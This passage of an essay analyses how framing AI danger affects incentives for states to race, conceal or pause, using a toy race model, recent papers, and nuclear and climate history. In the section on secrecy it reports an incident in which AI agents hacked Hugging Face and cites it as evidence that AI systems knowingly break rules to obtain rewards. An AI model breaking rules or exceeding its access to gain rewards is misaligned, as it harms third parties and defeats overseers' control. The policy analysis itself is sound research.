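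His summary doesn't clearly settle the case of a government that wants to protect only its own nation but fears the technology more than it fears any rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are fairly hopeful about this case, because cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control threaten each state as well as humanity, and therefore give even a selfish government reason to prevent them. Lewis-Jones makes the related point that a national policy undermines the nation's own survival if it ignores humanity's.

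A follower of Sears would reply that such a government may not stay focused on the technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this can happen. When the US government asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, companies adopted the language of national security in their responses. Amazon, for instance, linked national security to policies that encourage "technological dynamism and open markets." The paper argues that once officials equate the nation's security with its lead in AI, they treat almost any substantial regulation as a danger to national survival. They still want to protect the nation, but they now fear falling behind.

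Other states may also react to a measure in ways its supporters didn't intend. Wæver (2017), in *Afterword*, notes that one actor's securitization often leads others to securitize something else. If the United States restricted chip sales because it feared biological terrorism, Chinese officials might see this as an attempt to hold back their economy and begin to treat American policy as the threat.

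Wæver's comments on the Arctic also include a more encouraging example. In 2007 and 2008, the Danish foreign minister Per Stig Møller and others saw that disputes over Arctic territory might become a security issue. In the Ilulissat Declaration, the coastal states reassured one another that they would settle their claims through international law and geological research. They were still protecting their sovereignty, but they had agreed to treat the disagreement as legal and scientific. Rivalry between them became less threatening, although disputes with Indigenous peoples grew worse. The change was easier in the Arctic than it would be for AI because there was little military competition there beforehand.

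### Evidence that would separate the views

A good test would vary the description of the danger and the thing protected separately. Researchers could look for governments that all wanted to protect the nation but feared different dangers, some fearing misuse or loss of control and others a rival's lead. If only the governments that feared a rival raced, that would strongly support Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. If the others gradually began to race too, Sears's emphasis on the nation would look correct.

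It would also help to study leaders who claimed to defend humanity against a rival state. If they raced as readily as leaders who spoke only of the nation, that would count against Sears's theory. To test Hobson and Corry's objection, researchers would need cases in which governments accepted a claim that humanity faced an emergency and named no rival. Secrecy and lasting emergency powers in those cases would suggest that threat framing is dangerous whatever it is meant to protect.

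In each case, researchers would need to record what governments did as well as what they said, such as how much they spent, whether they delayed training, and whether they admitted inspectors. They would also need to record the order of events, because a government that has already decided to race may adopt the language of national security to justify the decision. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by following the same institution over time, since a defense commission and a health ministry would describe AI differently anyway. They would also have to include warnings that governments ignored, because Uchaev and Kvartalnov find that research on securitization generally neglects unsuccessful cases.

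## How each framing changes the incentive to race, conceal or stop

Until researchers make such comparisons, a simple model can illustrate why the framing of AI danger might change what a government does. The model below uses invented numbers and doesn't estimate any real risk.

### A small model of a race

Two states are building advanced AI, and each chooses to go fast or be careful. If they choose the same speed, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has a 0.8 chance. Each fast project adds 0.20 to the chance of a catastrophe that harms both states, and each careful project adds 0.05.

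R is the loss a state expects if its rival wins, and A is the loss it expects from a catastrophe. The state's total expected loss is R times the chance that the rival wins, plus A times the chance of catastrophe.

| This state | Rival | Chance the rival wins | Chance of catastrophe | Loss if R = 100, A = 100 | Loss if R = 20, A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5 | 0.10 | 60 | 20 |
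| Fast | Careful | 0.2 | 0.25 | 45 | 29 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.8 | 0.25 | 105 | 41 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.5 | 0.40 | 90 | 50 |

If the rival is careful, a state that goes fast cuts the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers the state's expected loss by 0.3R. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.25, which adds 0.15A to the expected loss. If the rival goes fast, a state that also goes fast cuts the rival's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.25 to 0.40, so the changes in expected loss are the same. Going fast therefore lowers the state's total expected loss whenever R is greater than 0.5A, whatever the rival does.

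When R and A are both 100, both states go fast and each expects to lose 90, though each would lose only 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When R is 20 and A is 100, both states are careful and each expects to lose 20. They don't need a treaty, because neither would gain by going fast.

### How framing changes the numbers

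National threat framing raises R because it presents a rival's victory to officials as a disaster. Humanity framing raises A, but a moderate rise may not be enough to make states careful. If R is 100, A must exceed 200 before a state does better by taking care. A warning that raised A from 100 to 150 would leave both states racing, and each would now expect to lose 110.

Humanity framing also has to persuade both governments, because if only one becomes careful, the other can go fast and expect to lose 45 instead of 90. Some speakers raise R and A together, as Aschenbrenner does when he warns about both Chinese dominance and loss of control. The first warning favors going fast and the second favors being careful, so officials' choice depends on which loss they think is larger.

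Risk framing can work by limiting what developers may do, without changing either loss. A cap of 0.10 on the chance of catastrophe from any one project would forbid a fast project but allow a careful one. If both states kept the cap, each would lose 60 even with R at 100. But if only one state kept the cap and its rival went fast, that state would lose 105, and could reduce its loss to 90 by waiving the cap. Anthropic faced similar pressure before it dropped its pledge to pause.

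### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that framing changes how bad officials think each outcome would be. If they had already made up their minds for other reasons, a different framing would change nothing. The model also leaves out war, the benefits of AI, other countries, and the companies and political parties within each state. It adds the two losses together, although after human extinction it wouldn't matter who had won the race.

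Trust does not matter in the model either, because each state's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model in which trust can matter. Two states choose between racing and pausing. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins.

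Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state will pause too as long as a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If its rival races, that threshold rises to 8.9 times. Between these thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does. National threat framing could then start a race by convincing each government that the other will race, even if nobody's view of the stakes changes.

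Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, and that governments' growing concern makes a moratorium more plausible. Their model supports the first claim better than the second. Much of their evidence of growing concern, including the Biden order that Trump later revoked, comes from 2023 and 2024. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

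They also acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, and expect a third competitor to make restraint harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead has competitors choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly all of AGI's economic value if the system is aligned, and suffers the harm of a global catastrophe if it isn't. The chance that the system is aligned depends on when it is deployed.

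### The arguments against racing

In the invented model, the case for going fast depends on three things that critics of racing dispute: how much a state loses if its rival wins, how much speed improves its chances of winning, and how much danger haste adds.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether losing the race would be as bad as officials fear. They think a state may need a very large lead to dominate the others. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centers.

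They also argue that haste weakens safety research. If racing doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Much of this research measures danger, which helps only if a developer can stop when the results are bad.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument in payoff tables, where higher numbers are better. In the first table, which represents the view of those who favor racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then make three changes:

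- They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added risks.
- They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is uncertain.
- They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring further benefits.

The result is a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set that order by their own judgment, so the tables summarize their argument without proving it. A state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, the worst result. The authors therefore take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

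In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the value of speed. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. Putting them off makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules would cause serious delay, and arriving first would improve security by more than unregulated development would harm it.

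Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a ranking of chatbots by users, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. This is good evidence that commercial chatbots are easy to catch up with, but weaker evidence about military uses or about AI that speeds up its own development, where a short lead might grow.

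Abiri also thinks that well-designed rules can help companies develop their products, because clear duties reduce uncertainty. If this lowered a fast state's chance of beating a careful one from 0.8 to 0.6 in the invented model, going fast would be worthwhile only when R was greater than 1.5A, so two states with equal R and A would choose care. But rules that require a developer to stop would still delay development, and such rules matter most for catastrophic risk.

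*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would expose a state to three dangers: its rival might overtake it, the competition might lead to war, and both sides might lose control of AI.

The invented model leaves out the second danger. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI capabilities, so two rivals might each expect to win a war. A state might also attack to stop a rival's lead, as Aschenbrenner concedes. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen soon, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and many officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Warnings that persuade those officials to take superintelligence seriously could make an attack more likely, especially if the warnings present a rival's lead as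 the main danger.

### The best reply from those who want a lead

People who favor keeping a lead can accept that a close race is dangerous and argue that the solution is a large lead. This is the safety argument in Aschenbrenner's essays, and the model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports it.

Suppose one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. With the other assumptions as before, the formulas imply that the leader would pause even while its rival raced. It would still have about a 62 percent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. An evenly matched state would not pause against a racing rival under the same conditions.

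The same calculation shows a weakness in the reply, since the state that is behind races because it would otherwise probably lose. The leader also has to gain its lead first, and two states that start out close must compete through the stage when cutting corners is most tempting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear experience to AI. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, finds that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous and that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

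Rendall and colleagues reply directly to Aschenbrenner that it is unclear how the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, or how it would then make China accept American safety rules. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power at home. They doubt that a government seeking dominance would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

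Another defense of speed is that safety research depends on advanced AI. Researchers may learn little about controlling powerful systems from weaker ones, and powerful systems could do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument but reply that many protections are social. Better AI might help people negotiate a treaty or write a law, but governments would still need time to agree on it.

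The case for a lead is therefore much stronger for a state that is already ahead and willing to slow down than for one starting a crash program. It is also stronger if the rival will race regardless. In the invented model with R and A at 100, a careful state facing a fast rival would do better by going fast.

Rendall and colleagues think China isn't obviously racing toward superintelligence, judging by what it says and does in public. They also note the lack of secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But public evidence can't rule out a hidden program, so each government's willingness to hold back depends partly on what the other keeps secret.

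### What secrecy protects

Besides protecting model weights and a lead over rivals, secrecy can keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. A detailed report of a biological weapons test, for example, could teach someone to make the weapon. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most AI companies are still at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level protects secrets against a determined effort by a powerful state.

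Secrecy may sometimes discourage a race. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes competitors more likely to neglect safety. A state that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect more uncertainty about who is ahead to make a mutual pause easier to sustain. But it could also make war more likely if each government overestimated its own position.

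It therefore helps to separate information about how a system works from information about how its developers behave. A government could protect its weights and research methods while disclosing accidents, test failures and decisions to stop. Framing the danger as a threat from a rival nation makes this harder because the rival could use almost any disclosure. An accident report might reveal what a model can do, which safeguard failed and how long the project will be delayed. Officials who see the rival as the main danger will want to classify all of this information.

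### What secrecy costs

Secrecy keeps other developers from learning from accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation. Rendall and colleagues cite both as evidence that some AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. If the agents had belonged to a classified military project, other companies with the same problem might never have heard about the incident. Staff might also have been less willing to report it internally if they feared punishment for a leak.

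Secrecy also weakens outside review. A classified project can hire reviewers, but they need security clearances, and the government that wants the project to succeed decides who gets one. Reviewers who can't publish their findings have less power to object if officials ignore them. Hatz reports a related argument by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within an organization and the trust that cooperation requires. Voters and legislators also lose influence, because they can't debate risks they don't know about.

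The third problem is that a rival can't confirm restraint. Suppose two states with R and A at 100 agree to be careful. A state that secretly goes fast lowers its expected loss from 60 to 45. But if the other state discovers this early enough to go fast too, the cheater's expected loss rises to 90. Cheating therefore lowers a state's expected loss only if the chance of such early discovery is less than one in three.

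If national threat framing raised R to 200, a state would gain by cheating unless the chance of discovery was at least 60 percent. This framing gives states more reason to hide their work and also means that an agreement between them needs better inspections.

Inspectors verifying a state's promises may learn things that the state has good reason to protect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call for methods that reveal as little as possible while still showing whether the state is keeping those promises. For example, inspectors might record how many chips a data center has and how much electricity it uses without seeing model weights. Sharing safety research raises a similar problem. Hatz, summarizing Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety, writes that rivals need more trust to share complex safety technology because explaining it may expose sensitive information.

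Humanity framing gives governments a reason to give up some secrecy, because a rival's accident would harm them too. They could share a method for preventing loss of control even with a state they distrusted. Risk framing encourages disclosure through reporting rules, but strict limits can tempt a company to hide bad test results, as Anthropic's old pledge could have done. A regulator can reduce this temptation by punishing concealment more heavily than the failure and protecting employees who report the concealment.

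Inspections will probably become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make large data centers unnecessary. Two states that wanted to verify each other's restraint would therefore find it easier to begin while the most dangerous projects still needed large data centers, which inspectors could visit.

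## What nuclear and climate history show

Governments faced a similar choice about inspection in 1946, when building an atomic bomb still required uranium mines and enormous factories. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed placing these under international control but failed to agree, and went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. By contrast, governments have mostly responded to climate change with targets, plans and regulations, even though politicians have described it as a catastrophe for many years.

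Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn against drawing lessons only from the outcome of the nuclear negotiations, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. They instead examine how officials reasoned during the negotiations, mostly on the American side because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

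### A crash program against Germany

The American atomic bomb project began as a response to a rival. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Several of the physicists who later built the bomb had fled Nazi rule and feared what Hitler would do with such a weapon.

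The Manhattan Project was national securitization with a very small audience. Roosevelt authorized it in late 1941 without public debate, and Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945.

The German atomic bomb program never got far. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at about that time, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

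The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a crash program can outlast the threat that justified it. It is less clear that the original framing kept the program going, since the war with Japan gave officials another reason to continue. It was also reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1941, when Germany had excellent physicists and no one in Washington could see how little progress they were making. But because both sides kept their work secret, the Americans spent years racing a competitor that had barely started.

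### From secret weapon to common danger

Some of the people who knew about the bomb tried to change how leaders saw it before anyone had used it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating over international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum to Roosevelt asked for a complete exchange of information but didn't explain how anyone would verify an agreement. Bohr left believing he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

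In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, proposed sharing the science behind the atomic bomb and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret. They thought that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, slightly later than Bush and Conant had estimated, and the test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

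After Hiroshima, scientists could warn the public as well. By the end of 1945, they had formed several groups to campaign for international control, and the idea had entered official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think proposals this radical can win serious support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is already in crisis.

Supporters of international control didn't all have the same motives. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had expected the bomb to strengthen his position against the Soviets. He accepted a more cooperative approach after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations. Humanity framing had made international control a respectable proposal, but some officials who adopted it still mainly wanted a national advantage.

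### The proposals of 1946

In December 1945, Joseph Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which the committee completed in March 1946.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants on fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its own plants among countries so that none would gain too large an advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

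The report's plan was closer to Corry's risk politics than to an emergency response. It named no enemy and proposed that a permanent technical body control the materials and factories needed to make a bomb. The plan was also very ambitious, because states would have had to give up ownership of a whole industry.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it considerably. In June 1946, he told the United Nations commission that its members had to choose "between the quick [living] and the dead." Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

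| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main method** | International ownership of materials and of all dangerous activities | International management of dangerous activities, with licenses and inspection for the rest | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| **Response to cheating** | Facilities spread among countries to limit the advantage of breaking away | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
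| **American weapons** | Phased handover after the authority began work | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch's speech shows that a government can describe a danger to all humanity and still propose terms that protect its own lead. The Soviet plan called violations a "crime against humanity," but historians believe that Moscow never expected anyone to accept it and wanted to use it for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American program. By mid-1946, the Truman administration had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. In the final vote that December, ten members supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

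### What framing can explain about the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined," meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. At least three of those causes don't depend much on how anyone described the bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly made it hard to agree on the order of the steps toward disarmament. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the process without losing much. Under the Gromyko Plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. Even if both governments had fully agreed about the danger to humanity, each could still have refused to go first, much like the states in the invented model of a race.

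Verification was another obstacle. Inspectors searching for hidden factories would have learned much about Soviet industry, and the United States, which had the bomb, could have used that information to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe think that such a trade-off between transparency and security may be impossible to overcome. The Acheson-Lilienthal report also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, a treatment meant to make it hard to use in weapons but still useful in power plants. Other scientists correctly doubted this as soon as the report became public.

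Distrust had been growing since early 1945 and became much worse while Oppenheimer's group was writing. In February and March 1946, a Soviet spy ring came to light, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline, and Churchill gave his speech about an "Iron Curtain" across Europe. American officials feared the Soviet Union partly because of what it was doing.

Framing had a clearer effect on how Americans thought about secrecy. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it got out. Scientists had little success explaining that the basic science was already public and that a bomb also required money, industry and experience. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, kept repeating the idea of a single secret because it helped him oppose international control. People who think one piece of information protects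 the nation see sharing any information as surrender.

Groves also supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, in August 1945. He wanted to justify the project's cost and set a limit on what others could reveal. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves saw the danger almost entirely as a matter of national secrets, yet he badly misjudged which information mattered.

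The emphasis on punishment also made compromise harder. Baruch insisted on removing the Security Council veto so that no violator could block a response. Acheson and others replied that a serious violation would end cooperation anyway, and that the remaining countries could then act without the Council. But Baruch had told Americans that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to give way.

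These mistakes made the negotiations worse, but correcting them probably would not have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer, better-informed policymaking would have been enough, and think success would have required radically different circumstances. The most plausible exception is approaching Stalin earlier, as Bohr advised, because that would have come before the American monopoly and the worst of the distrust. But Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, and there is little sign that he ever seriously considered international control.

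Sears attributed the same failure to leaders fearing their rival more than the bomb. That describes 1946 fairly, but it doesn't separate two possible causes of the fear. If the fear came from how advisers described the rival, a different description might have helped, but a better warning about humanity's survival would have changed much less if the cause was spies, troops and an unequal balance of power. The evidence from 1946 fits the second explanation better, and suggests that framing made an already difficult negotiation somewhat worse.

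### How the bomb became hard to give up

Matthew Rendall, a critic of an AI race, offers another explanation in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He builds on Sears but emphasizes that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb was an existential threat. Some doubted that it endangered all of humanity, and others doubted that it required extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded.

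Rendall calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects. By the time they agree that it is dangerous, they have built institutions and habits around it that make change difficult.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's history, the world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. By then it was easier to believe that a war could end civilization, but both countries had organized their defense around nuclear weapons.

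Rendall also argues that nuclear weapons seem to solve the problem of major war, because many people believe they make such wars less frequent, though a nuclear war would be much worse. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), he calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the people who keep the weapons benefit at once, while most of the harm will probably fall on later generations.

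The argument depends on how a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Rendall thinks the yearly chance is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. At 1 percent a year, the chance is about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. But a president who served for eight years would have about a 92 percent chance of leaving office without a war, so each leader can reasonably expect to avoid a disaster that is likely to happen eventually.

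Rendall uses opinion surveys to show that people can accept a warning without demanding action. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. In three surveys from 2015 to 2018, between 75 and 80 percent of Russians agreed that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet inflation was a more pressing concern in both countries in 2022, even after Russia invaded Ukraine. In a 1980s study, Americans who hadn't chosen nuclear war as the country's most important problem most often said it was a worry for the distant future.

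These answers suggest that humanity framing may not work by persuasion alone. The respondents seemed to accept that the danger was enormous, but they did not treat it as urgent, and many felt they could do nothing about it.

In an earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall argues against defenders of deterrence that keeping nuclear weapons is foolish if they don't reduce war, and that if they do, present generations gain safety at the expense of people who will live through the eventual catastrophe or after it.

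Defenders can reply that later generations benefit too, because a conventional war between great powers could kill tens of millions of people and damage the world those generations inherit. They can also dispute the assumption that the yearly risk stays constant. If it began at 1 percent and fell by half every decade, the total chance of nuclear war would never exceed about 18 percent. Rendall accepts that political change could solve the problem before a war begins, but he doubts that states are making the necessary changes.

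Lock-in is also a matter of degree, since the two superpowers greatly reduced their arsenals after the 1980s. Rendall himself cites Mikhail Gorbachev as a leader who acted partly out of deep concern about nuclear war. Severe economic problems also gave Gorbachev a national reason to seek reductions. Concern for humanity and national interest therefore favored the same policy, as Lewis-Jones hopes they will in future nuclear politics.

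*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing but relies little on framing to explain it. Strong cooperation is difficult when a technology is new because states don't know who will gain from it or how dangerous it will be, and they differ in their ability to develop it. Agreement becomes easier as uncertainty falls, but by then industries and existing rules limit what states are willing to change. The paper illustrates this with nuclear power and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or biological parts), and finds that rules tend to become firmer over time but not much more ambitious. If this explanation is right, even a very persuasive description of the danger would have a limited effect.

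### What Sears counted as success

Sears compared warnings about the atomic bomb with later warnings to see why states sometimes act on them. His most useful contrast is between nuclear and biological weapons. The great powers failed to agree on how to control atomic energy in 1946, but by 1972 they had agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons. Sears attributed the difference mainly to consensus between the great powers.

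Consensus is almost part of the result that Sears wanted to explain. A treaty between great powers requires them to agree, so finding agreement in the successful case and rivalry in the failed one does little to explain how the agreement arose. He would need evidence that leaders came to see the weapons as a common danger before they became willing to give them up.

Biological weapons were also less useful militarily than atomic bombs because they were slow and unpredictable, and could infect the attacker's own troops. President Richard Nixon gave up the American program in 1969, when the United States still had nuclear weapons for deterrence, so national security alone could explain the decision.

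Whether a treaty counts as a success also depends on what a researcher measures. The Biological Weapons Convention got states to sign a strong prohibition, but it was at best a partial success at stopping them from making the weapons, because the Soviet Union ran a secret program that the treaty had no inspection system to reveal. The Baruch Plan would have been much stricter about compliance, but it never came into force.

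Other scholars of securitization have struggled with this problem. *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* objects that the Copenhagen School counts a securitization as successful only when it leads to extraordinary measures, although governments often pursue security through ordinary ones. It also questions why scholars, rather than the people involved, should set the standard for success. An outside standard is reasonable for Sears's purpose because leaders could be satisfied with measures that left humanity in danger.

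A fairer comparison would record separately whether leaders accepted the danger, what they signed, whether they complied, and whether the danger fell. For atomic energy in 1946, there was some acceptance of the danger but no agreement. For biological weapons, there was an agreement, but the Soviet Union complied poorly. Neither case shows that framing a danger as one to all humanity was enough to produce restraint, though together they still support Sears's claim that great-power rivalry can prevent it.

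### Climate change as a threat in name

Climate change also shows some signs of securitization. In 2004, the British government's chief scientific adviser, David King, called it a more serious problem than terrorism. In 2007, Britain used its presidency of the United Nations Security Council to hold the council's first debate on the subject.

Corry used climate change to argue that much of what scholars had called securitization was really riskification. Politicians talked about security and described terrible outcomes, but they mostly proposed lasting programs to cut emissions and make societies less vulnerable. Margaret Beckett, the British minister who chaired the Security Council debate, said the threat to climate security came "not from outside but from within," which is very close to Corry's idea of a risk as a condition that people can govern.

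Corry would say that many governments accepted a claim about climate change that called for precaution instead of emergency powers. Someone who sees climate change as a failed securitization would assume that governments ignored the alarm. On Corry's reading, the lack of emergency measures doesn't show this, though governments may still have done too little.

Methmann and Rothe agree about the outcome but think the alarm was important in justifying routine risk management. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* finds this pattern in international discussions of emissions cuts, adaptation and the security effects of climate change. Methmann and Rothe compare it with the way the Christian clergy relied on images of the apocalypse to guide believers' daily lives.

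The study analyzes language, so it can't show how much governments would have done without the apocalyptic images. But people who want emergency measures will find little encouragement in it, since decades of talk about catastrophe mostly led to routine administration.

A British case study, *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, gives more detail about how this happened. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues searched government and parliamentary websites for documents that discussed climate change or related hazards together with security. They found over 400 results and analyzed 70 documents in depth. In January 2015, they also held an eight-hour focus group with 23 security experts and senior policymakers. The participants raised climate change unprompted as an important part of Britain's security agenda.

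Chmutina and colleagues found that security language had become more common but often supported familiar policies. Britain's 2010 National Security Strategy called climate change a "risk multiplier," meaning that it makes existing tensions worse. The phrase sounds alarming but supports a fairly modest response, because if climate change only adds to old problems, officials can do more of what they already do and avoid expensive changes to the economy.

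British policy also moved from mitigation (reducing emissions) toward adaptation (preparing for their effects), mainly because of a series of floods and other severe weather. But a government that wants to protect only its own territory, rather than humanity as a whole, also has more reason to choose adaptation. A flood barrier protects the country that builds it, whereas a cut in emissions mostly helps people elsewhere.

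The study covers only Britain and uses only documents that already connected climate with security, so it can't show how important that connection was in British climate policy as a whole. It is better evidence of what officials meant by security language, which was often quite ordinary.

### Whether risk politics restrained emissions

Risk politics did produce some lasting restraint. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legal target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050, and later governments kept the law and made the target stricter. British emissions have since fallen to roughly half their 1990 level. Part of that fall came from replacing coal with gas and from changes in industry that began before the law.

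The worldwide result was much weaker, since global emissions kept growing for decades after governments first promised to control them. Climate policy lasted fairly well in some countries but didn't match the size of the danger. In terms of the AI debate, governments accepted the idea of a safety margin and then failed to keep within it.

That failure doesn't show that a threat framing would have worked better. The costs of cutting emissions come long before most of the benefits, and declaring an emergency would not change that. A threat framing might also direct attention to borders and armed forces. Chmutina and colleagues report that some scholars worry that security framing leads to military responses and less work on the causes of climate change. They also describe how Donald Trump's first administration strongly emphasized national borders while denying the climate threat.

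McDonald notes that governments respond to both terrorism and climate change mainly by managing uncertain risks. They acted far more urgently against terrorism, so this approach alone can't explain why climate action was modest. Terrorism probably drew a stronger response because it involved a hostile group, sudden attacks and agencies ready to respond, none of which climate change had to the same extent.

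Rhinard and colleagues had difficulty telling risk-oriented adaptation from ordinary politics, which points to a weakness of risk framing. Risk framing can last because it fits into normal government, but once it does, ministers may give up the safety margin without admitting it.

### How the two cases differ from AI

Three differences limit what these cases can show about AI.

| | Atomic bomb in 1946 | Climate change | Advanced AI |
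|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Two destroyed cities | Gradual damage and more severe weather | Smaller incidents, but no global catastrophe |
| **Who must be restrained** | One state with the bomb and a few that could build it | Nearly every country and industry | A few leading developers, with others able to follow |
| **Military value** | Very high, but limited once a state can retaliate | Little direct value in emissions, though armies use fuel | Potentially very high, with no clear limit |

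Hiroshima showed everyone what a single bomb could do to a city, which gave supporters of nuclear control a kind of evidence that people who warn about AI don't have. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI accidents are harder to understand, and that the danger can seem theoretical or fantastic. The 1946 negotiations failed even with that evidence, so a warning about AI may need more than technical agreement among scientists. But a visible AI disaster could come too late to help, especially if people couldn't recover from the first serious loss of control.

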